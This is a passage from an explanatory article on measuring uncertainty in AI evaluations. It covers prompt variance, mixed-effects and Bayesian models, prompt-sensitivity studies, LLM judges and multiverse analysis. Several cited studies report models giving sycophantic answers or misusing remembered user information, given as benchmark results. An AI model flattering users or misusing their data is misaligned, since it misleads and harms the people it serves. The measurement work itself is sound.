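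The design with fifty prompts is a useful compromise. Its standard error is only 1.4 points, and testers can still estimate the prompt variance from the fifty group averages. That estimate would typically be within about 0.002 of the true value of 0.004, which is slightly more accurate than an estimate from ten prompts on a shared set of 200 items. The design can't separate the item-by-prompt component from the item component and the residual, so testers who want to estimate it also need a small crossed pilot.

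### Three to five prompts

The calculations so far treat the components as known, but real testers have to estimate them, and an estimate of prompt variance from a handful of prompts is very imprecise. Suppose the observed standard deviation between prompts is 6.3 points. If prompt effects follow a bell curve and each prompt's average is precise, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is as follows.

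| Number of prompts | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 to 39.6 points |
| 5 | 3.8 to 18.1 points |
| 10 | 4.3 to 11.5 points |
| 30 | 5.0 to 8.5 points |

More items would not narrow these intervals, because the sample size is the number of prompts. With three prompts, the true standard deviation could be six times the observed one. Testers who get similar scores from three prompts may have picked similar prompts, so their scores are weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

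The weakness also affects the interval for the mean. In Messing's simulations with three variants, nominal 95% intervals that included the estimated prompt variance contained the true value only 80–90% of the time. He restored the intended coverage with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new datasets from the fitted model and re-estimates the variance components in each. When prompts account for most of the error, a simpler correction is to multiply the standard error by 4.30 for three prompts or 2.78 for five, instead of 1.96. The larger multipliers come from the t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation.

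Other random factors have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With five models, the estimate is 0.251, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. That range includes both a test that cannot distinguish the models at all and one that ranks them well.

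### Right-or-wrong scores

The model above adds effects directly to a success rate, which cannot be right near the ends of the scale. A prompt that adds 6 points on average cannot add 6 points to an item that the AI model already solves 98% of the time. A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding the effects on the log-odds scale:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ

Here p is the probability of success for one item under one prompt, and μ is now an average log-odds. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. In the hypothetical evaluation, a prompt one standard deviation better than average would add about 0.66 to the log-odds of every item. An item with a 50% success rate would rise to 66%, but one at 95% would rise only to 97%, and one at 5% only to 9%. Averaged over all the items, the gain is about 6.3 points, as before.

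This version has no residual variance to estimate, because p already determines how much a single attempt varies by chance. To compare this chance variation with the other components, statisticians give it a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents. It models pass-or-fail results directly because the ordinary linear approximation is particularly misleading when models solve nearly all the tasks or nearly none.

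Shares of variance from linear and logistic models are not directly comparable because they depend on the scale of the analysis. When Messing refitted his MMLU results with a logistic model, the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, though items remained by far the largest source of variance.

If the threshold is a success rate, testers should also convert each cell's log-odds to a probability before averaging, because averaging the log-odds first gives a different result. For example, items with log-odds of −3 and +1 have success rates of about 5% and 73%, which average 39%. Their average log-odds is −1, which corresponds to a success rate of only 27%.

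Even the logistic model sometimes fits badly. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to analyze results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. They ran each task about ten times. The AI models usually succeeded every time or failed every time, so repeating the same prompt on tasks like these adds almost no information. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success probability, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial one.

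### What priors add

HiBayES is a Bayesian framework. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each unknown quantity. The software then updates the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues designed the framework partly for expensive agent tests, which may yield fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

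Mixed-effects models use partial pooling, which pulls each prompt's estimate towards the average of the others. The fewer results a prompt has, the stronger the pull. This keeps a prompt from looking excellent because of three lucky successes.

With few prompts, a prior also helps by excluding implausible values. Data from three prompts cannot rule out a standard deviation of 39 points, but nobody who has worked with competent paraphrases would expect one that large. Using the whole posterior, instead of a single best estimate of each variance component, carries the remaining uncertainty about the components into the final answer. Hardy and Kim calculated the reliability of their lesson ratings this way.

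When an evaluation has a threshold, it is useful to report the probability that the model's true rate exceeds it, which testers can calculate from a posterior. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers and point out that few people would consider a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous. The developer can decide in advance how high the probability must be to trigger stronger safeguards.

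The drawback is that the prior strongly influences the estimate when the sample is small. In one of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the standard deviation between subject domains that puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They did not propose it for prompts, but if testers in the hypothetical evaluation used it that way, they would start 95% sure that prompts vary by less than about 2 points, when the true figure is 6.3. Data from three or five prompts might not be enough to change that conclusion.

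Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating scores from the prior alone to check whether they look plausible. For a decision near a threshold, testers should also repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the testers need more prompts.

A prior cannot make up for a design that confounds two factors. If testers use one prompt for model A and another for model B, they cannot tell from the data whether the model or the prompt caused the difference in scores. A Bayesian program will still estimate both effects, but the prior determines how the difference is divided between them. Hardy and colleagues give this warning about leaderboards where some groups of models and scaffolds never overlap.

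Luettgau and colleagues mention prompts as a possible source of variation, but none of their three worked examples has a prompt term. The examples compare subject domains, models and levels of reasoning effort. Testers could add a prompt term to the framework without changing its basic method.

### NIST AI 800-3: items but not prompts

The February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3 is the closest thing to official guidance on using mixed-effects models in AI evaluations. In it, Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy, which treats items as fixed, is an AI model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy treats items as random and is the model's performance on all the questions that could have been included.

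NIST tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). It compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, the family that includes the logistic model. According to NIST, the usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions, which benchmark accuracy treats as fixed. That standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gives narrower intervals if its extra assumptions hold. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

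The fitted model also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Testers can use such estimates to find faulty questions.

Both NIST and Messing describe the model as dividing the variance into two parts, one between questions and one within them, with no part for prompts. If every attempt uses the same prompt, the prompt's effect shifts the whole average and appears in neither part.

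In the hypothetical evaluation, with one prompt on 2,000 items, the standard error is 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy under that prompt, 1.1 points for generalized accuracy under that prompt, and 6.4 points for accuracy over items and prompts together. NIST's distinction accounts for the increase from 0.7 to 1.1 points but not the increase from 1.1 to 6.4, which is more than ten times as large. The mathematics also allows evaluators to add a random effect for prompts.

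### Total Evaluation Error

Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework covers prompts, along with items, temperatures, repeated calls and LLM judges. He named it after a tradition in survey research that counts every stage of a survey as a source of error.

His safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe responses in 12 hazard categories. He collected four models' responses to 36 requests and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a request paired with a response. Three LLM judges rated the items under several wordings of the grading instructions. The judges found 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mostly about the other 6%.

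| Source of variance in the average safety rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the grading instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the grading instructions, across all judges | under 0.5% |

The last row concerns the wording of the instructions to the judges. Messing did not reword the requests to the tested models, so the figure cannot show how much their behaviour depends on wording. Wording had some effect even on the judges, since a given version of the instructions made some of them stricter relative to the others.

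Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each was projected to halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

On the 200 MMLU questions, which are scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, far more than prompts did. Both shares depend on the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, the variance due to questions would be a hundredth as large, while the general effect of each prompt would stay the same.

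Messing used MMLU to compare ways of spending a fixed budget. Asking each question three times under one prompt produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the design the projection recommended. Asking each question once worked well until he ran out of questions, after which a larger budget didn't help. The recommended design added questions first, then prompts, and at larger budgets it had about half the error. Its intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% at the two smallest budgets when each question was asked three times.

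The most direct test of the theory is the coverage result on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses to the same request and vote for the better one. Messing had LLM judges rate such pairs, treating each pair as an item. As he added pairs, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often, while the corrected intervals still contained it 95% of the time. The designs he chose by projection also agreed with the human voters 5.5 percentage points more often per match.

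In the safety example and another on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the corrected errors are right and the estimates are unbiased, a 95% confidence interval built from the ordinary ones would contain the true value only about 44% to 64% of the time.

Messing had an LLM write the prompt variants. They may resemble each other more than prompts written by different people would, so he treats his estimates of prompt variance as a lower bound. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all three judges share, such as leniency toward the same kind of response.

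### Rankings and absolute scores

Prompt effects partly cancel when testers only want to rank models. If a prompt raises every model's score by 5 points, the order stays the same. The ranking can change when model and prompt interact, meaning that a prompt raises one model's score more than another's.

Hardy and colleagues measured the equivalent problem for scaffolds on 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) had generalizability coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994, so the benchmarks ranked them reliably. For the underlying models, the coefficients ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised these coefficients by at most 0.097, because most of the uncertainty came from having too few scaffolds. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, which makes their estimates of scaffold variance imprecise.

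Anand found a similar ceiling for judges. With a single judge drawn from six current models, the coefficient on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, cannot exceed 0.798 however many items testers add. When the judges compared two answers instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. Testers can cancel that bias by running each comparison in both orders.

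Prompt effects cancel less when a developer compares one model's score with a fixed dangerous-capability threshold than when it ranks models against each other. A prompt that raises every model's score by 5 points leaves the ranking unchanged, but it may push a model over the threshold.

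## How much prompts change measured results

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spaces, capitals and separators, moved one model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared rewordings of the instructions for 39 tasks and found that rewording also changed how models ranked. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another.

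Both examples are extremes. Sclar and colleagues tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The T0pp example comes from the two wordings whose rankings differed most, out of more than 10,000 possible pairs for that task. Each wording's score came from only 100 questions, so its standard error could be as high as 5 points, and some of the reordering was probably due to chance. More recent studies differ on how large the typical effect is.

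### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest recent effects. They altered the prompts of eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Average accuracy fell by up to about 21%, and the alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results.

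The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure uses the most harmful alteration of its type on each benchmark, so it overstates the typical loss.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
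| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The 21% figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with five extra characters, such as quotation marks, at each end of the prompt. Typos hurt every model's performance, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being garbled, which is far worse than most people's typing.

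Paraphrases come closest to the prompts that testers sample when they treat prompt choice as random. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.2 points. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote all the paraphrases, and the researchers note that an LLM's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardizing the language.

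A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where only two adjacent models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings more, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. The averages were 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

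### Sensitivity caused by scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from faulty scoring, as when software misread the responses to one of the ARC-Challenge prompts described earlier. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge that read each response alongside the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer, regardless of what the model writes.

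On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open-weight models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

Human graders checked 600 answers from each benchmark and largely agreed with the LLM judge. Conventional scoring software can also work when it recognizes equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the software treats expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same, and model rankings were about as stable with it as with the judge.

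Hua and colleagues conclude that scoring methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than weaknesses in the models do. The evidence is weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Some templates also changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and this change in answer format is particularly likely to cause errors in rigid scoring.

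The spreads published in the early studies also reflect both wrong answers and right answers that the scoring missed. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on two of their three benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the answer options, and found even larger spreads when they required the response to begin with the exact answer.

Romanou and colleagues reduced this problem on multiple-choice questions by letting models reason freely before putting a letter in a marked answer field. But their software read only that field, so some of the losses may still be formatting failures.

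### Small average changes, many changed answers

Average accuracy can stay stable across wordings even when results on many individual items change. *Same Question, Different Answers* compares the original wording of questions from four benchmarks with paraphrases that passed checks for equivalent meaning. Across 13 models, average accuracy over the wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3.

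The individual answers were much less stable. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, correctly answered 16.9% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, under the original wording. Its score was also 16.9% when based on its most common result across all wordings of each question. But for 23% of the questions, the most common result differed from the original one. The score stayed the same because equal numbers of questions gained and lost a correct answer, while some changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

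In Hua and colleagues' data, Gemma-2's average score on ARC-Challenge also barely changed across prompt templates. But human graders found that the model answered 14% of 50 sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

Not every changed answer is due to wording. A model with a 50% chance of solving an item will often succeed once and fail once on the same prompt. In the hypothetical evaluation, single attempts under two different prompts would disagree on 26% of items, but two attempts under the same prompt would already disagree on 19%. (The probability of disagreement is twice the variance that the two attempts do not share: 2 × 0.13 for different prompts and 2 × 0.096 for the same prompt.)

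The experiments in *Same Question, Different Answers* had models choose the most probable next word each time, so that repeating a question should give the same answer. But if two answers are almost equally probable, a small change in wording may change which one the model gives, even if neither wording is clearer.

### Ranges and shares of variance

Studies also differ in how they summarize the effect of prompts. A range is the best prompt's score minus the worst prompt's. A variance share is the fraction of total variation that comes from prompts. The table below applies several such summaries to the same model, items and prompts in the hypothetical evaluation.

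| Summary of the prompt effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between prompts | 6.3 points |
| Average range over 3 prompts | 11 points |
| Average range over 10 prompts | 19 points |
| Average range over 100 prompts | 32 points |
| General prompt effect, as a share of the variance of a single result | 1.6% |
| General prompt effect, as a share of the variance of an average over 2,000 items under one prompt | 97% |
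| All variation within an item, as a share of the variance of a single result | 52% |

The range grows with the number of prompts because each new prompt is another chance for an extreme score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the range over ten prompts averages about 3.1 standard deviations. By that conversion, Sclar and colleagues' median gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, well below the 6.3 in the hypothetical evaluation.

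The last row uses Romanou and colleagues' definition of the prompt share, which includes all the variation in a model's results on an item across the altered prompts. This combines the general effect of each prompt, the item-by-prompt interaction and, because they ran each prompt only once, chance variation between attempts. They therefore treat the share as an upper bound. In the hypothetical evaluation, the three components add up to 0.13 out of 0.25, so a study could find that prompts account for half the variance even though the general prompt effect accounts for only 1.6%.

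Romanou and colleagues attribute over half the variance on MMLU to prompts, while Messing's figure was 2.7%. The figures differ partly because Messing counted only effects that persist across items and used ordinary rewordings without typos or padding.

The share of variance explained by prompts also depends on which prompts a study includes. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 4% of the variance in their number.

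Five of these prompts used distinct strategies, such as giving an example, warning against generic ideas or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Four were minor variations on the baseline: a rewording, a formatting change, a different order of information and a version full of typos. Originality, rated on a five-point scale, averaged 3.49 for the baseline, 3.48 to 3.63 for the minor variations and 3.89 for the "most creative person" prompt.

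The variance among the baseline and its four minor variations is about a seventh of the variance among all ten prompts. If the other sources of variation stayed the same, prompt choice would account for roughly 8% of the variance in originality in a study of those five prompts alone, instead of 36%. The share may be even lower for pure paraphrases, because the rewording that scored 3.63 also asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses".

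The 4% for the number of ideas, by contrast, understates how much prompts mattered. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet cut the average number from 58 to 20. The share is small because the models differed even more, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to more than 150 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's count also varied greatly from one run to the next.

### Tests of safety and behaviour

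When an LLM grades a safety test, the result depends on both the tested model's prompt and the judge's prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the judge's prompt. Six models each responded once to each of 400 requests for harmful content from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded these responses under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm.

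The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 judge prompts, all applied to the same responses. Some prompts asked for a claim-by-claim analysis or gave the judge an expert persona, but even among prompts with the same structure and framing, rewording moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

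The range, averaged over the six models, was by far the largest for requests involving copyright, at 39.6 points. It was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, the categories closest to dangerous-capability thresholds. Without human labels, Zhang could not determine which judge prompt was most accurate.

DeepSeek V3's results also combine a large range with a small variance share. The 12 harmful rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so their variance is about 4% of the variance of a single harmful-or-safe judgment. The difference between 13% and 37% would still matter a great deal to a developer who compares the harmful rate with a fixed limit.

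Recent evidence on rewording the tested model's own prompt is more limited, and much of it shows little change. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests models on choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. An LLM rewrote each of 285 such questions once, and 262 of the rewrites passed checks that they kept the original meaning. Across four models, the new wordings produced no statistically reliable shift in what the models protected first.

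*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing it into unrelated conversations. When 50 samples were paraphrased, the failure rate for such intrusions went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a separate measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. With 50 samples, an 8-point change is a net difference of only four responses.

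Both tests reworded each item separately, so helpful and unhelpful rewordings tend to cancel out. The results suggest that the original wordings were not unusually favourable or unfavourable overall. They cannot show whether individual decisions stayed the same, or whether rewording an instruction shared by all the items would change the total score.

In a five-day project, participants in a 2026 AI safety training programme tested 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy under 26 variations of the prompts, from typos to changes of tone and framing. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the variations, and deeper changes did not consistently have larger effects than superficial ones. In the sycophancy test, the variations changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did, but this pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

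The most consistent effect was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models. This variation changes the framing of the request rather than paraphrasing it. The project covered 78 combinations of test and variation, about four of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The participants used only two or three original prompts per test and repeated each variation four times, and many scores were already close to the top or bottom of the scale. The project was too small to establish a general effect of wording or to rule one out.

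Framing can have a much larger effect than any of these paraphrases. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same vote, with 20 trials of each. Anyone who chose option A would survive, and anyone who chose option B would die unless enough others chose it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the description stressed the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

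The outcomes are the same in both versions, except that the second does not say what happens in a tie. But only the first states that anyone who chooses A will survive, which readers of the second have to work out themselves. Models may have treated the two as different problems, so the 64.5-point gap should not be used as an estimate of how much paraphrasing affects results.

### Newer models

The clearest evidence that a stronger model's results are stable across prompts comes from a test on which the model scored close to 100%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three very different prompts. One just asked the question, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and work through every option, and one demanded a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

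A difference can be real but too small for a significance test to detect, so Ku also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in all nine comparisons.

Scores this close to 100% have little room to rise, but that cannot fully explain the small changes, because two small models that scored 57% and 63% with the simplest prompt also changed by no more than 1.5 points. Their results were too noisy to pass the equivalence tests, however. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of these models' scores had ranged from 53% to 70% across prompts, a statistically significant difference that disappeared with the larger set. Mizrahi and colleagues' 100-question samples could have produced similar spurious differences.

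GPT-5 looks stable in Ku's results but sensitive in Romanou and colleagues'. This may be partly because Ku let it reason before answering, while Romanou and colleagues allowed only minimal reasoning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and turning on reasoning improved consistency further, though many answers still changed. But reasoning seems to help little with garbled text. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

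For recent models answering short questions with a clear right answer, competent rewording usually changes the average score by at most a point or two if the scoring is accurate. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is the main exception. Individual answers change more often, and heavy typos still lower scores.

The effect of prompt choice is harder to predict for dangerous-capability evaluations near a threshold. They often involve long tasks with tools, while these studies used short questions and single requests. A model that succeeds about half the time may also have many items on which a small change can alter the result, unlike a model that scores 98%. Testers should therefore estimate prompt variance in a pilot on their own tasks instead of using a figure from a benchmark.

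## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A random effect suits differences between prompts that testers cannot predict, such as those between paraphrases. Testers also make choices they can name, such as the framing, the answer format and the scoring rule, and often several options are defensible. In a multiverse analysis, they run every defensible combination and report all the results.

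### One data set, 120 analyses

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed multiverse analysis as a remedy for selective reporting in psychology. They reanalysed a study of 275 women in which the original researchers had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, whom to call single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed 180 combinations of these choices, drawing mostly on options that the original researchers had used in other papers. They dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to estimate their next period. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

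In a second study, of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. Much depended on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. Steegen et al. recommend "deflating" a multiverse by removing such ambiguities. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance, stops them from choosing an analysis for its result, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible combinations, and readers still see only one. The same is true of an evaluation with a single prompt that the testers fixed in advance.

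Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method, specification curve analysis. A specification is one complete combination of choices. Researchers sort the estimates from lowest to highest, plot them as a curve, and mark below each point the options that produced it. Then they test all the specifications jointly, whereas Steegen et al. offered no overall verdict. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, recount the best-known example, which used 1,728 specifications to test a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

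### A grid of twelve cells

Suppose the testers in the hypothetical evaluation want to know how much their result depends on three choices. They can make a plain request, present it as an exam question, or say that it comes from a professional safety team. The model can write an answer or pick one from a list. The testers can score the answer with software that looks for an exact match with the answer key, or with an LLM judge.

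The choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The success rates below are invented, and each is an average over so many paraphrases that we can treat it as exact. The plain request with a written answer graded by a judge gives the 40% seen earlier.

| Framing | Written, judge | Written, exact match | Multiple choice, judge | Multiple choice, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 18% | 45% | 44% |
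| Exam | 43% | 21% | 48% | 46% |
| Professional | 51% | 12% | 56% | 45% |

The next step is to drop indefensible combinations. Exact matching marks a correct written answer wrong if its wording differs from the key, so the testers have to drop the three cells in that column. They can see this from the design and should do it before running anything. The table includes these cells only to show later what would happen if they were kept.

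The testers run the other nine combinations, sort the results and mark which options produced each one. A plot of this would be a specification curve.

| Success rate | Framing | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Plain | Written | Judge |
| 43% | Exam | Written | Judge |
| 44% | Plain | Multiple choice | Exact match |
| 45% | Plain | Multiple choice | Judge |
| 45% | Professional | Multiple choice | Exact match |
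| 46% | Exam | Multiple choice | Exact match |
| 48% | Exam | Multiple choice | Judge |
| 51% | Professional | Written | Judge |
| 56% | Professional | Multiple choice | Judge |

Both results above the 50% threshold use both the professional framing and the judge. That framing raises the score by 11 points with the judge but by only 1 point with exact matching, because it also leads the model to surround its answer with explanations that the matching software cannot read. Results in larger multiverses can also depend on a combination of choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 specifications for a question about immigration and welfare, and no single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones.

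The last step, testing the whole curve against a null hypothesis, requires another model for comparison. Suppose the developer says that this model is better than its predecessor, which scores lower in all nine specifications. All nine use the same items, so their results are not independent. To account for this, the testers toss a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two models' results on that item in all nine specifications. This removes any real difference between the models but keeps the correlations between specifications. They then recompute the median gap over the nine specifications and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffled data sets have a median gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01.

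*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, reports doubts about how to interpret this p-value and whether the null hypothesis is sensible. Here, the null hypothesis is that the two models do equally well in every specification. Rejecting it does not show that the new model is better in any particular specification. The test is also of little use to a developer with one model and a fixed threshold, since there is no obvious "no effect" value to compare the score with.

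### Safety Under Scaffolding

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six leading models from early 2026 on 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold alternates reasoning with tool use. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer. The map-reduce scaffold breaks a question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately, and combines the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

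Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop with map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to one more unsafe answer in every 14. Part of the drop came from a change of format, because most items were multiple-choice and map-reduce's sub-questions usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

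A separate experiment compared the two formats using 220 items and five models. Open-ended questions gave higher safety scores than multiple-choice ones, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. On MMLU, the knowledge test, multiple choice scored 9.2 points higher. The model that resisted sycophancy best also changed with the format, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended answers. However, software scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. In the invented grid, the judge scores both formats, so the two effects can be separated, and the format effect is 5 points under every framing.

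The averages also hide opposite changes in individual models, so they are of little use to a company that uses one of those models. Map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but the share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

All these differences come from the experiment, in which Gringras changed what the models received and collected new responses. The specification curve instead varies how existing responses are analysed. The main curve combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers, which makes 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all of them, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. At the median of 0.62, the odds of a safe answer with map-reduce were 62% of the odds without a scaffold. The small effect of ReAct was significant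 in only 12 of the 18 specifications.

A wider, exploratory curve varied nine analytic choices and had 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them, and its odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those and significantly below 1 in 233. Gringras had planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications with 500 permutations. He warns that counts of significant results do not test the curve as a whole.

The map-reduce result held in all eighteen specifications, which is good evidence that it does not depend on those three analytic choices. Because every specification reuses the same responses, the analysis does not test whether the result would hold with a reworded prompt or a different version of the scaffold. The main curve also leaves out the choice of how to score refusals. Searching for refusal keywords instead of using an LLM judge, as Gringras did, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four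 of the study's five exploratory findings.

A multiverse analysis can also miss plain mistakes. In a side test, the scoring software sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer, which inflated the gap between two commercial scaffolds to 48 points. The gap shrank to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses, as it was not visible in the specification curve.

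The study's generalizability coefficient of 0.251 is very imprecise, and it also depends on analytic choices. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, falls to 0 on the data before exclusions, and is 0.37 with an estimation method that can include all six models. These four values support Gringras's conclusion that a single composite safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

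### When the prompt is the choice

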